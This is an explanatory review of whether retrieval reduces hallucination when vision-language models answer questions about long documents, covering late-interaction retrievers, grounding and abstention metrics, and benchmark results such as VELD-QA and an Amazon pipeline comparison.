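# Does retrieval reduce hallucination when vision-language models answer questions about long documents, and how is grounding measured?

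## How retrieval works on long documents, and what counts as a grounded answer

Long-document visual question answering means answering questions about documents that run to tens or hundreds of pages and mix prose with tables, charts and figures, typically annual reports, scientific papers and equipment manuals. Most current systems are built around a vision-language model, which takes text and images as input and writes text. Designers can give the model the whole document, or they can add a search step, called retrieval, that selects the pages, passages or page regions most relevant to the question and gives the model only those. *A Task-Centric Survey of Long-Document Visual Question Answering* (Tong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 150 papers and found a retrieval step in about 80% of the methods.

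Retrieval is appealing partly because it might reduce hallucination. A hallucination here is a claim that a model attributes to the document but that the document contradicts or does not support. An answer is grounded if the supplied source supports every claim in it. Both terms describe whether the document supports an answer, which is a different question from whether the answer is true. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), following an earlier taxonomy, separates factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable knowledge about the world, from faithfulness errors, which concern the supplied context or instructions. Suppose a company's annual report gives its headcount as 4,100, and the company later corrects the figure to 4,300. If a model is asked what headcount the report gives and answers 4,300 from memory, the answer is correct about the company but unfaithful to the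 report.

### How a document reaches the model

A vision-language model can receive a PDF as extracted text, as page images, or as both. Text extraction reads the characters from the file or, for a scan, recognises them in the image. The result is compact and easy to search. But as Tong and colleagues note, any recognition error passes on to later steps, and the conversion may lose the layout, table structure and the link between a figure and the words about it. Page images keep all three if their resolution is high enough for the model to read the small print.

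In the Amazon study *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA*, Ak, Mohta and colleagues (2026) documented how Anthropic's Claude service converts PDFs. With the citations feature on, the service turned each page into an image and supplied it with the page's extracted text. A three-page file came to about 7,000 tokens, the small units in which models take in text and images. With the feature off, the service supplied only the text, at about 1,000 tokens for the same pages, and the model could not analyse charts or layout.

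A 100-page report can be too long to give a model all at once. Ak and colleagues measured roughly 2,050 tokens a page on documents of 50 to 100 pages. At that rate, 100 pages would reach about the 200,000-token limit of the models they used. The service they used also capped each request at 100 pages. To send longer documents as images alone, they had to pack several pages into each image, so the model received about 60 tokens a page, compared with about 914 for documents below the cap. A page reduced to 60 tokens is close to unreadable. In a separate test with five pages per question, accuracy fell from 50.8% to 29.6% when the researchers limited the longest side of each page image to 512 pixels.

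These caps apply to one service and a 2025 model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and such limits tend to loosen. Looser limits would not make the evidence less sparse. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a large set of questions for which annotators marked the gold pages, the pages that contain the evidence for the answer. Gold pages made up a median of 1.7% of a document, or about two pages of a 100-page report. In the remaining pages, a model can find a similar table, last year's figure or the wrong subsidiary instead.

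### The retrieval pipeline

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named retrieval-augmented generation in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, where they connected a language model to a searchable index of Wikipedia. The method has four steps when applied to a single long document.

1. Index the document. Software divides it into pages or smaller pieces and turns each piece into one or more vectors, lists of numbers arranged so that pieces with similar meaning get similar lists. This happens once, before anyone asks a question.
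2. Rank the pieces. When a question arrives, the retriever turns it into vectors too and scores every piece by its similarity to the question.
3. Keep the k pieces with the highest scores and discard the rest. This is top-k retrieval, and k is often between three and ten.
4. Answer. A vision-language model, in this role the reader, receives the question and the k pieces and writes the answer.

López, Llabrés and Valveny (2025), in *Enhancing Document VQA Models via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a text version and an image version of the pipeline. The text version split the extracted text into chunks of about 60 tokens, with neighbouring chunks overlapping by 10. The retriever selected the 20 chunks closest to the question. A reranker, a slower model that processes the question together with each chunk, then kept the best 10, and the reader received their text and the matching crops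 of the page images. The image version skipped text extraction. It cut the page images into overlapping horizontal strips and passed the best five to the reader.

Whether retrieval finds the page with the answer depends on how the ranking measures relevance. *VisR-Bench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks when the first train leaves in the morning. The page most similar to the question may well be a photograph of a train, while the answer is in a timetable.

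### The late-interaction score

Many of the experiments on long documents use one family of retrievers, which rank page images directly. *ColPali* (2024) introduced the retriever of that name after finding that, in ordinary industrial pipelines, improving text recognition, layout detection and captioning helped retrieval on visually rich pages more than improving the embedding model did. ColPali skips those steps. It divides each page image into small patches and produces a vector of 128 numbers for each patch and for each token of the question.

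The scoring rule is late interaction, which *ColBERT* (2020) had introduced for text passages. For each question token, find the page patch that matches it best, then add up those best matches:

score(question, page) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · pⱼ)

Here qᵢ is the vector of the i-th question token, pⱼ is the vector of the j-th patch, and their dot product qᵢ · pⱼ grows with their similarity. The example below uses invented similarities for a question with three tokens, "solar", "capacity" and "2030", and two pages with two patches each.

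| Question token | Page 12: chart title | Page 12: chart axis | Page 40: photograph | Page 40: caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| solar | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| capacity | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2030 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Page 12 scores 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.4, and page 40 scores 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.4. Page 12 ranks higher because every word of the question matches some part of it well, even though the photograph of solar panels on page 40 is the document's best match for "solar". A retriever that compressed each page into one vector would blend the chart axis with everything else on the page and might lose the strong match for "2030".

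*A model and package for German ColBERT* (2025) explains the scoring rule by comparing it to a word count. If similarity were 1 for identical words and 0 for all others, the score would be the number of the question's words that occur in the document. Late interaction is a soft version of that count, in which near-synonyms earn partial credit. It is called "late" because the model encodes the question and the page separately before comparing them. The page vectors can therefore be stored in an index ahead of time, which makes ranking fast.

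Training teaches the retriever which page goes with which question. *ColPali* reports 118,695 such pairs. For each pair, the training loss is log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺)), where s⁺ is the score of the right page and s⁻ is the highest score of any wrong page in the same batch. The loss is close to zero when s⁺ is well above s⁻ and grows as the gap shrinks. This training does not test whether a page contains the answer to a question. The retriever also returns its k highest-scoring pages for every question, even if the document does not answer it.

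On the English part of VisR-Bench, Chen and colleagues found that ColQwen2, a close relative of ColPali, ranked the evidence page first for 75.2% of questions and among the first five for 94.1%. The figures for BM25, a classic method that matches words in the extracted text, were 42.5% and 67.1%. ColQwen2 had the most trouble with tables, ranking the right page first for 67.4% of table questions, compared with 83.7% of questions about plain text. Chen and colleagues credit late interaction for part of the lead over retrievers that use one vector per page, but the systems also use different underlying models, and the best single-vector system was close behind, with the evidence page in its top five for 91.2% of questions. All of these figures would probably be lower for a 100-page report, because the documents in VisR-Bench average about 18 pages and each question has exactly one evidence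 page.

### Four outcomes

Once the reader has its pages, its response falls into one of four classes. Suppose someone asks how much energy use fell, and the answer, 12%, is on page 37 of a report.

| Outcome | Example | Counted by accuracy as |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and supported | "12%", citing page 37 | correct |
| Correct but unsupported or wrongly cited | "12%", citing page 5, which is about something else | correct |
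| Wrong | "21%" | incorrect |
| Declined | "The pages supplied do not give this figure" | usually incorrect |

The last column shows the problem with most of the evidence in this field. Accuracy, by far the most common measure, groups the four classes into two, but those two groups don't match the division between grounded and ungrounded answers.

A correct answer can be unsupported for different reasons. The model may have recalled or guessed the figure without using the document, which makes the answer ungrounded. Or it may have read the figure on page 37 and then cited the wrong page, which is a failure of attribution, the task of identifying the page or region that supports an answer. The response can look the same in both cases, and a reader who checks the cited page will not find support for it. Some benchmarks check citations more finely than by page. They compare the rectangle a model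 draws around its evidence with one drawn by an annotator, and measure how much of their combined area overlaps (intersection over union).

Declining to answer, or abstention, is the right response when the evidence is missing. The question may be unanswerable, meaning the answer is nowhere in the document, or the retriever may have failed to pass on the page that holds it. If the reader model was given the evidence, declining fails the user, though less badly than a false figure would.

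Deciding which answers are wrong also takes care, because the result depends on the grader. Ak and colleagues found that the official scorers of the two benchmarks they used, which compare whole strings, gave zero to correct answers given inside an explanatory sentence, so they had to extract the short answer before scoring. Other benchmarks use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's answers against a reference. Sourati and colleagues used one for VELD-QA, with half credit for partly correct answers, and they state that their score does not measure citation faithfulness.

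### Why accuracy is not a hallucination rate

Choosing between systems on accuracy alone can favor the one that gives more wrong answers. Suppose two systems each receive 100 answerable questions. System A answers all 100 and gets 75 right. System B answers 80, gets 70 right and declines the other 20. A is more accurate, by 75% to 70%, but it gives 25 wrong answers and B gives 10. Of the answers each system gave, 25% of A's and 12.5% of B's are wrong.

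Real models show the same pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24% of questions, wrong on 75% and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and declined 52%. SimpleQA supplies no documents, so these are factuality errors and the percentages do not carry over to document questions, but there too a model can make fewer errors by declining more often, without getting more answers right.

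Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that scoring models on accuracy encourages hallucination. When a declined question scores the same zero as a wrong answer, a guess can only raise the score. As a simple remedy, they had four leading models answer each question twice and withheld the answer if the two versions disagreed. Wrong answers and accuracy both fell for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy.

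They propose subtracting a penalty L for each wrong answer and telling the model the penalty in advance. Of the two systems above, A would score 75 − 25L and B would score 70 − 10L. The scores are equal at L = 1/3, and B scores higher with any larger penalty. At L = 1, for example, A scores 50 and B scores 60. The right value of L depends on how serious a mistake is in a given use, and ordinary accuracy is the score when L is zero.

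Penalizing wrong answers still does not count correct answers that lack support. If 15 of A's 75 correct answers came from memory, without support in the supplied pages, then 40 of its 100 answers were ungrounded (those 15 plus the 25 wrong ones), but neither its accuracy nor its error rate would show this. The error rate is a better guide to hallucination than accuracy, but finding unsupported correct answers requires checking each answer against its source.

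### Where retrieval can help and where it can harm

A simple identity separates the work of the retriever from the work of the reader:

P(correct) = P(found) × P(correct given found) + P(missed) × P(correct given missed)

Evidence is "found" when the k pages passed to the reader include all the gold pages, and "missed" when at least one is absent. Suppose the retriever finds the evidence for 85% of questions, and the reader is right 80% of the time when the evidence is found and 20% of the time when it is missed. Overall accuracy is then 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.71. A reader that receives the whole document always has the gold pages, so in this example retrieval is more accurate if that reader answers fewer than 71% of questions correctly.

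Retrieval should raise P(correct given found) because the reader has fewer irrelevant pages to confuse with the right one and can receive each page at full resolution. With the relevant passage in its input, a model may also rely less on what it learned in training. Early evidence on this last point is encouraging. When Lewis and colleagues had people compare 452 pairs of generated texts, they judged the retrieval system more factual in 42.7% of cases and the same kind of model without retrieval more factual in 7.1%. But the model without retrieval had no source at all, while for long documents the alternative to retrieval is a model given the entire document. The result is therefore little evidence that retrieval helps with long documents.

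López and colleagues made the more relevant comparison, against models that received all the pages. On documents of up to 20 pages, the text version of their pipeline raised the score of one reader, Qwen2.5-VL, by 22.5 points on a 100-point measure of how closely an answer's wording matches the reference. The same reader gained 4.0 and 2.0 points on two other sets of questions. The image version, with a different reader, lost 0.8 points on one set, DUDE, whose questions need more reasoning. López and colleagues suspect that the selection removed context that whole pages would have kept. The loss is small, but their proposed explanation is the standard objection to retrieval. A question such as "how many of the regional offices missed their target?" may draw on eight pages that each look only mildly relevant alone. Tong and colleagues make the general point that pieces can each be relevant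 without being sufficient together.

Raising k, the number of pages retrieved, makes a miss less likely but also brings back the distraction that retrieval was meant to remove. When Ak and colleagues varied k for Claude Sonnet 4.5, accuracy peaked at ten pages and had declined by twenty.

Where annotators have marked the gold pages, questions can be split by whether the retriever found all of them. Sourati and colleagues did this with k set at three. The retriever found all the gold pages for 886 of 1,039 questions on multi-page documents, or 85%. On those questions, the two Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower with the three retrieved pages than with the gold pages alone. On questions where a gold page was missing, they scored 35 to 39 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, lost 25.9 points even when every gold page was present, so two or three pages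 are already enough to reduce some models' accuracy.

The last term of the formula, P(correct given missed), counts answers that can be correct without being grounded, and it is seldom zero. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found their system right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Some of these answers may have been legitimate inferences from clues in the passages, and on a benchmark that marks evidence pages, an annotator may have overlooked a second page that also holds the evidence. Most of the rest must come from memory or luck. They raise accuracy, although a system built to be faithful should have declined those questions. In the worked example above, the term contributes 3 of the 71 percentage points of accuracy. Unless some of those 3 points come from legitimate inference or overlooked evidence, at most 68% of that system's responses can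 be both correct and grounded, and fewer if the reader sometimes answered from memory even when the right page was retrieved.

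## Accuracy with no document, retrieved pages, gold pages and every page: VELD-QA

To measure what retrieval contributes, Sourati and colleagues (October 2026) asked nine vision-language models the same VELD-QA questions and changed only the pages they received. The models answered with no document, with the three pages a retriever ranked highest, with the gold pages, and with every page of the document. The score without a document shows how much a model can recall or guess, and the score with the gold pages shows how well it reads when the relevant pages have already been found. A designer can choose only between retrieved pages and the whole document, because nobody marks the gold pages of a new report in advance.

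### The questions and the scoring

VELD-QA has 15,000 questions about 5,859 English PDFs totaling 372,445 pages. Trained annotators wrote all of the questions, which cost more than generating them with a language model would have. But Borchmann, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2026) warn in *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* that generated questions may favor models similar to the one that wrote them.

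The questions are split evenly among charts, tables and pages with complex layouts. Every chart question comes from a single-page PDF with at least two charts. The table questions come from documents of 5 to 1,138 pages, and the layout questions from documents of 7 to 1,798 pages. For nearly every table document, annotators also copied three tables by hand into spreadsheets, which Sourati and colleagues later used to check how well models read tables.

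The models answered 1,452 test questions, 413 (28%) of them about charts. A model judge gave half credit for partly correct answers, so a score of 80% can include a fair number of them. A second judge from another company gave the same score to 88.9% of a sample of answers.

### Four scores for each model

The table gives accuracy in percent for the seven proprietary models. The last column compares the two practical settings on the same questions, so its values can differ slightly from the result of subtracting the rounded scores.

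| Model | No document | Three retrieved pages | Every page | Gold pages | Every page minus retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6 | 51.7 | 46.1 | 70.5 | −5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 59.4 | 56.0 | 74.0 | −3.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 16.5 | 60.8 | 56.6 | 64.6 | −4.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0 | 71.3 | 72.0 | 76.0 | +0.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 80.2 | +2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18.1 | 74.9 | 78.9 | 81.2 | +4.0 |
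| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 74.9 | 79.1 | 81.7 | +4.3 |

The other two models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Google's Gemma 3 12B had the lowest gold-page score of the nine, 39.1%. Meta's MUSE Glimmer 30B scored 73.9% with the gold pages, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 53.2% with every page, 13.3 points lower than with retrieved pages.

No model scored above 21.4% without the document. Scores on table questions ranged from 1.6% to 4.2%, so a correct answer about a table very probably came from the pages. A correct answer about a chart is weaker evidence that the model read the pages, because some chart questions have only two possible answers and a model can guess. Borchmann and colleagues ran a similar check on MADQA, their benchmark of 2,250 questions over 800 PDFs. Six models given only the question answered 9.1% to 15.2% correctly. On average, about 3 percentage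 points came from chance on yes/no and two-way questions, and about 8 came from facts the models had memorized in training.

On VELD-QA, five of the nine models scored lower with every page than with three retrieved pages, GPT-5.5 showed no clear difference, and GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models scored higher. The three strongest models gained 5 to 8 points from reading every page of documents up to 100 pages long, but only 1.6 to 3.5 points on longer documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with retrieval once documents passed 20 pages, and above 100 pages it scored 11.5 points lower when given every page.

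A model given the whole document can do badly partly because it still has to find the right page, now without a retriever. Zhu, Meng and colleagues (2025) report in *DocLens* that Gemini 2.5 Pro identified only 68% of the evidence pages on MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark whose documents average 49 pages. When they gave the model the extracted text along with the page images and pooled the pages it picked over several attempts, it found 97.3%. Much of the difficulty of reading a whole document may therefore lie in finding the relevant pages.

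Even with the gold pages, the best score was 81.7%, and 9.2% of the test questions got no fully correct answer from any model. Questions about tables make up 37% of the test set but 62% of those unsolved questions. The best gold-page score was 76.0% on tables and 88.9% on complex layouts. Some errors in retrieval systems would therefore remain even with a perfect retriever.

### When the retriever misses a page

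Sourati and colleagues also scored the retrievers separately, on the 1,039 questions about multi-page documents. The table gives the percentage of gold pages that each retriever placed in its top three. E5 ranks pages by their extracted text, unlike ColQwen2 and ColPali.

| Retriever | All questions | One gold page | Two or more | Up to 20 pages long | 21–100 pages | 101–300 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
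| ColQwen2 | 88.3 | 90.9 | 73.3 | 92.4 | 87.8 | 85.4 |
| ColPali | 82.9 | 85.2 | 70.0 | 88.2 | 82.9 | 78.9 |
| E5 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 46.8 | 76.5 | 63.5 | 53.0 |

The two image retrievers lost more accuracy when the evidence was spread over several pages than when the document was longer. ColQwen2 dropped about 18 points when a question had two or more gold pages, and 7 points between the shortest and longest documents. This fits the standard objection to retrieval, since a page with one half of a comparison may match the question only weakly. The text retriever's accuracy fell sharply in both cases.

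Retrieving more pages helps, up to a point. ColQwen2 placed 96.0% of the gold pages in its top ten. But when Xia, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same retriever on MMLongBench-Doc in *Found but Not Read*, with 16 pages per question, it returned all the evidence for only 84.4% of questions. That share was 94% for documents of up to 30 pages and 64% for documents of more than 120.

Removing a single gold page can more than halve accuracy. *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on MMLongBench-Doc questions that need several pages. Accuracy was 39.2% when the model had all of the gold pages. It fell to 15.9% without the page the retriever had ranked highest and to 18.5% without the one it had ranked lowest, so a low rank doesn't mean a system can safely drop a page.

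In VELD-QA, most of the accuracy that the stronger models lose with retrieval comes from missed pages. The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost little when the retriever found every gold page, but 35 to 39 points when it missed any. Sourati and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 8.0 points lower with retrieved pages than with gold pages, and that questions where the retriever missed a gold page accounted for 5.1 of those points. A perfect retriever would add only 6 to 8 points to the overall scores of the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra, which still fell 18 to 20 points short of 100% when given the gold pages.

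### When the model misreads a page it has

The two Gemini models failed differently. Even when the three retrieved pages included every gold page, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.9 points lower than with the gold pages alone, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a larger drop. These drops account for 83% to 88% of the accuracy the two models lost with retrieval. In 87% of the errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it.

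Sourati and colleagues attribute this to interference from the extra pages, and their controls support this explanation. The gold-page and retrieval runs used the same prompt, software and image resolution, and the gap disappeared on chart questions, where both settings supply the same single page. *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* tested interference more directly by keeping all the gold pages in the input and adding up to 18 related but unneeded pages. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 54.4% to 43.2% and Gemma 3 12B from 46.1% to 31.4%, with the largest drop after the first three added pages. Every addition also turned some wrong answers into right ones, so the net figures understate how many answers changed.

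These errors would pass a grounding check that tests only whether the model cited the right page. The cited page contradicts the answer, but someone has to read the table to see that.

#### What the table transcriptions add

Sourati and colleagues tested how well models read the gold pages by giving them the pages a second time, along with the annotators' transcription of the relevant table. A model that read the pages perfectly would gain no new information from the transcription, because the table is already on the page.

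With gold pages, transcriptions of the tables raised accuracy on table questions by 13.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 14.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Prose descriptions of the tables helped GPT-5.4 less, by 5.6 points. The largest gain with gold pages was 17.4 points, on questions that require comparing values. With retrieved pages, the transcriptions raised accuracy by as much as 22.7 points, but there they can also supply values from a page the retriever missed.

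Accuracy differed greatly between kinds of document. With the gold pages, the nine models averaged 74.3% on tables from academic and scientific documents but only 28.9% on tables from financial reports. With retrieved pages, their average on the financial tables was 17.1%. When GPT-5.4 received the transcriptions as well, its score on the financial tables rose from 27.7% to 68.5%, compared with a gain of 5.7 points on the academic ones. The figures were already on the page, but for most of these questions the model had failed to read them. For anyone planning to use such a system on annual reports, this result matters more than the overall accuracy.

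The kind of document mattered for complex layouts too. In financial and business reports, the models scored about ten points lower with retrieved pages than with gold pages, close to the 11.8-point gap on tables from financial reports. In academic documents, they scored almost the same with retrieved pages (63.7%) as with gold pages (64.0%), and the obstacle was reading the layout.

The transcriptions make tables legible, but they also identify the relevant table, because annotators chose the one that each question was about. The experiment cannot separate these two effects.

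Xia and colleagues came closer to separating them. They gave small open models images of 16 pages that contained nearly all the evidence, then the same images plus text that software had extracted from them. The text raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points. Giving the models cropped images of the same passages, without the extracted text, recovered 87% to 92% of that gain. Drawing red boxes around the passages on the full pages recovered none of it. The models could evidently read the passages, but needed them separated from the crowded page. The passages were mostly prose and the models were far weaker than GPT-5.4, so the finding may not carry over to dense financial tables, where a model must also keep rows and columns straight.

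Transcribing every table in a new document by hand is impractical, but software can produce an imperfect version. *OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on almost a century of US Treasury bulletins, which are full of nested tables. Agents built on leading models averaged 34.1% on the original files. Their scores rose by 16.1% in relative terms, or roughly five or six points, when parsing software first converted the files into structured text. This gain is much smaller than the one from hand-made transcriptions of financial tables in VELD-QA, although the questions and models differ too much for a direct comparison.

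Some table errors would remain even with a perfect transcription, because the questions require more than one number. With retrieved pages, the nine VELD-QA models scored 24.6 points lower on comparative table questions and 28.2 points lower on analytical ones than on questions that require a single value. The gaps were similar with gold pages and with every page, so retrieval is not the cause.

### Agents compared on the same model

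Unlike a retrieval pipeline, which searches once, an agent can look at what it found and search again, which should help when the first three pages are not enough. Sourati and colleagues compared six such systems on the questions that every system answered, using GPT-5.4 as the reader for all of them. The differences below are in points relative to plain retrieval of three pages, with 95% confidence intervals for the overall figure.

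| System | Accuracy | Overall difference | Charts | Tables | Layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold pages | 78.8 | +4.5 (2.7 to 6.2) | −1.6 | +10.2 | +5.2 |
| SimpleDoc | 77.9 | +3.5 (1.4 to 5.7) | +1.9 | +8.0 | +1.0 |
| DocLens | 77.8 | +2.1 (−0.1 to 4.3) | −1.5 | +6.5 | +1.8 |
| MDocAgent | 76.6 | +2.2 (0.0 to 4.2) | −1.3 | +8.4 | −0.1 |
| LAD-RAG | 75.7 | +1.3 (−0.6 to 3.1) | −1.0 | +4.8 | +0.3 |
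| Three retrieved pages | 74.4 | | | | |
| Every page | 72.3 | −2.0 (−4.2 to 0.1) | −6.6 | +3.8 | −2.9 |
| DocAgent | 69.9 | −4.5 (−7.1 to −2.3) | −8.6 | +0.7 | −5.2 |
| MADQA agent | 61.4 | −12.9 (−16.0 to −10.3) | −26.5 | −0.7 | −10.4 |

Only SimpleDoc, which reranks candidate pages by their summaries and can then search again, was clearly better than plain retrieval. The improvement from MDocAgent, which passes the same three pages to several specialized agents, was borderline statistically significant. Almost all of the gains came from table questions.

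They were also expensive. Per question, MDocAgent cost 2.6 times as much as plain retrieval, LAD-RAG 5 times, SimpleDoc 20 times and DocLens 66 times, while reading every page cost about 10 times as much. Most of SimpleDoc's cost comes from summarizing each page in advance, so its cost per question would fall if people asked many questions about the same document.

DocLens did much better in its developers' own tests. It has a model list the relevant pages from the whole document, crops out their charts and tables, generates several candidate answers and has the model choose among them. Zhu and colleagues report that it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MMLongBench-Doc from 58.1% to 67.6%, only 1.5 points below the score with gold pages. But in the 58.1% baseline, the model read every page as an image, without extracted text. Adding the text raised the score to 63.3% without DocLens, which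 is more than half of the improvement. The baseline in the VELD-QA comparison also uses retrieval and a different reader model, which leaves less room to improve.

On the unanswerable questions in MMLongBench-Doc, DocLens scored 13.8 points higher than the same model given images and text, which is direct evidence of less fabrication. VELD-QA could not have shown this improvement, because all its questions have answers in the document.

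LAD-RAG maps each document as a graph of page elements and their relations, which an agent then searches. *LAD-RAG* (2025) reports that it retrieved the complete evidence for more than 90% of questions on average across four benchmarks. Sourati and several of the VELD-QA team also built LAD-RAG, so its modest result here is more credible than a large lead would have been. When both systems supplied the same number of pages, LAD-RAG scored 3.6 points higher than ColPali overall and 14.8 points higher on questions whose evidence spans several pages. Such an agent seems worth considering for those questions, even though its overall lead over three retrieved pages is too small to rely on.

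The MADQA agent, which came last here, did well on its own benchmark. With GPT-5 as the reader, it scored 77.7% there, against 49.6% for the same model with OpenAI's ready-made file search. With Gemini 3 Pro, its lead over Google's equivalent was smaller, 82.2% to 78.6%. The agent searches the text of pages, and the answers to MADQA's questions appear as words or numbers in the documents. Many chart questions in VELD-QA require estimating a value from a plotted line or bar, and the agent lost 26.5 points on charts but less than one on tables. A ranking of these systems on one mix of questions is not a reliable guide to choosing a system for a different mix.

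### What the design leaves uncertain

The chart questions shrink the apparent effect of retrieval. Their documents have only one page, so retrieval should make no difference on them, and including them dilutes any gain or loss on the other 72% of the test set. Claude Opus 5.5 lost 6.9 points when it received retrieved pages instead of gold ones. Counting only multi-page documents, the loss would be about 9.6 points (6.9 divided by 0.716). Gemini 2.5 Pro's 14.6-point loss would be about 20.

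The retriever also differed between models. GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models received pages from ColPali, while the Gemini models, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.5 received them from ColQwen2, which placed 5.4 percentage points more of the gold pages in its top three. The three models that did better with every page than with retrieved pages were the three that received pages from ColPali, the weaker retriever.

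A rough calculation suggests that this explains only part of why Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored higher with every page than with retrieved pages. Suppose ColQwen2 would have retrieved all the evidence for another 5.4% of the multi-page questions, and that accuracy on those questions would have risen by the 35 to 39 points these models lost when retrieval missed evidence. Their scores with retrieval would then rise by about 1.4 points over the whole test set. The advantage of reading every page would shrink from 4.3 points to about 2.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 2.8 to about 1.4 for GPT-6 Astra, a difference small enough to be doubtful.

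The scores for reading every page need the most caution. Models read long documents in batches, so when the evidence for a question was split between two batches, the model never saw both pages together. The two open-weight models had a limit of 16,384 tokens. If each page took 1,000 tokens, they could read about 16 pages at a time, and a 100-page report would take seven batches. MUSE Glimmer's 13.3-point loss may be due to batching as much as to any difficulty with long documents.

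On charts, GPT-5.4 scored 6.6 points lower with "every page" than with retrieval, although the document has only one page and both settings supply it. Something other than extra pages must have differed between the two runs, perhaps the prompt or the way the software rendered the page. The gold-page and retrieval runs, which shared a prompt and rendering, differed by only 1.6 points on charts. Without the charts, GPT-5.4 does better with every page than with retrieval on tables and worse on layouts, and the overall deficit of 2.0 points largely disappears. The case for retrieval over full-document reading is therefore weaker for this model than its overall score suggests, though retrieval remains far cheaper.

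Like most accuracy measures, VELD-QA's does not separate refusals from wrong answers, which limits what it shows about hallucination. *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* used a judge that labeled each answer correct, incorrect or abstained. When Qwen3-VL-8B was told to say so if the evidence did not answer the question, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 52.5% to 41.4%, which VELD-QA's measure would count only as a worse result. But wrong answers also fell, from 41.3% to 30.9%, because refusals rose from 6.2% to 27.7%. On unanswerable questions, the model correctly refused 74.6% of the time, up from 45.5%.

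The strongest models lost 35 to 39 points when a gold page was missing, and this result is ambiguous in the same way. They may have mostly declined those questions, in which case they behaved faithfully and the retriever was at fault, or they may have mostly answered with a number from another page, in which case retrieval led them to hallucinate. Their accuracy would be the same either way. The Gemini models' errors are less ambiguous, because those models had the right page, cited it and still gave the wrong number.

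## Retrieved pages, whole documents and searching agents: Amazon's comparison

In VELD-QA, models that received every page had to read long documents in batches, so a low score could reflect how the pages were provided as much as how well the models read them. In their Amazon study, Ak and colleagues varied how the pages were provided. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three sizes of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They used 1,082 questions about 135 PDFs from MMLongBench-Doc, and 2,325 questions about 396 documents of 51 to 149 pages from LongDocURL.

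The model received the original PDF, an image of every page, the extracted text alone, or images of the five pages a retriever ranked highest. In another setting, the model worked as an agent and chose what to open. The table gives Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in percent under each benchmark's official scorer, with the average number of input tokens per question.

| Input to Sonnet 4.5 | MMLongBench-Doc | Tokens | LongDocURL | Tokens |
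|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PDF | 52.2 | 80,000 | 41.4 | 150,000 |
| Images of every page | 47.7 | 32,000 | 36.0 | 44,000 |
| Extracted text, layout kept | 48.0 | 27,000 | 58.2 | 61,000 |
| Five retrieved pages, best retriever | 53.3 | 7,600 | 64.4 | 7,400 |
| Agent with six tools | 62.5 | 20,000 | 65.9 | 21,000 |

Differences of less than about 3 points on MMLongBench-Doc, or 2 on LongDocURL, are within the noise.

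On MMLongBench-Doc, five retrieved pages beat images of every page by 5.6 points and used less than a quarter of the tokens. Much of that lead may come from resolution. To fit every page, the researchers limited page images to 1,024 pixels, but they sent retrieved pages without that limit. When they applied the limit to five pages retrieved by ColQwen2.5, a newer relative of ColPali, accuracy fell from 50.8% to 48.4%, about the same as with every page. There is therefore little sign here that the extra pages themselves lowered Sonnet's accuracy. Retrieval still helps in practice, because sending fewer pages leaves room for sharper images.

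The token counts also leave out the tokens used for retrieval. The 53.3% score came from a two-stage retriever. Nemotron-ColEmbed, another late-interaction model, shortlisted up to 50 pages, and then a copy of Qwen3.5-9B, which the researchers call Scout, picked five of them. Scout read 33 pages per question on average, using about 63,000 tokens. Without Scout, Sonnet scored 50.8%.

With Qwen3.5-9B as the reader, five retrieved pages scored about the same as the full document (56.4% against 55.9%) and took 9,000 tokens to read instead of 33,000. But this count again leaves out the tokens Scout used to choose the pages. With those included, the pipeline used more tokens than simply reading the whole document. When ColQwen2.5 chose the pages, Qwen3.5-9B scored 54.1%, and the gap from the full-document score is still small enough to be noise. ColQwen2.5 needs no language model when a question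 arrives, so this pipeline did use fewer tokens than reading the whole document.

### Which retriever, and how many pages

The study measured retrievers by Hit@5, the share of answerable questions for which at least one evidence page is among the top five.

| Retriever | What it searches | MMLongBench-Doc | LongDocURL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | words | 65.6 | 74.0 |
| BGE-M3 | text vectors | 70.8 | 77.4 |
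| BM25 plus a reranker | words, then text | 77.0 | 86.9 |
| ColQwen2.5 | page images | 84.2 | 90.1 |
| Nemotron-ColEmbed | page images | 88.9 | 93.8 |
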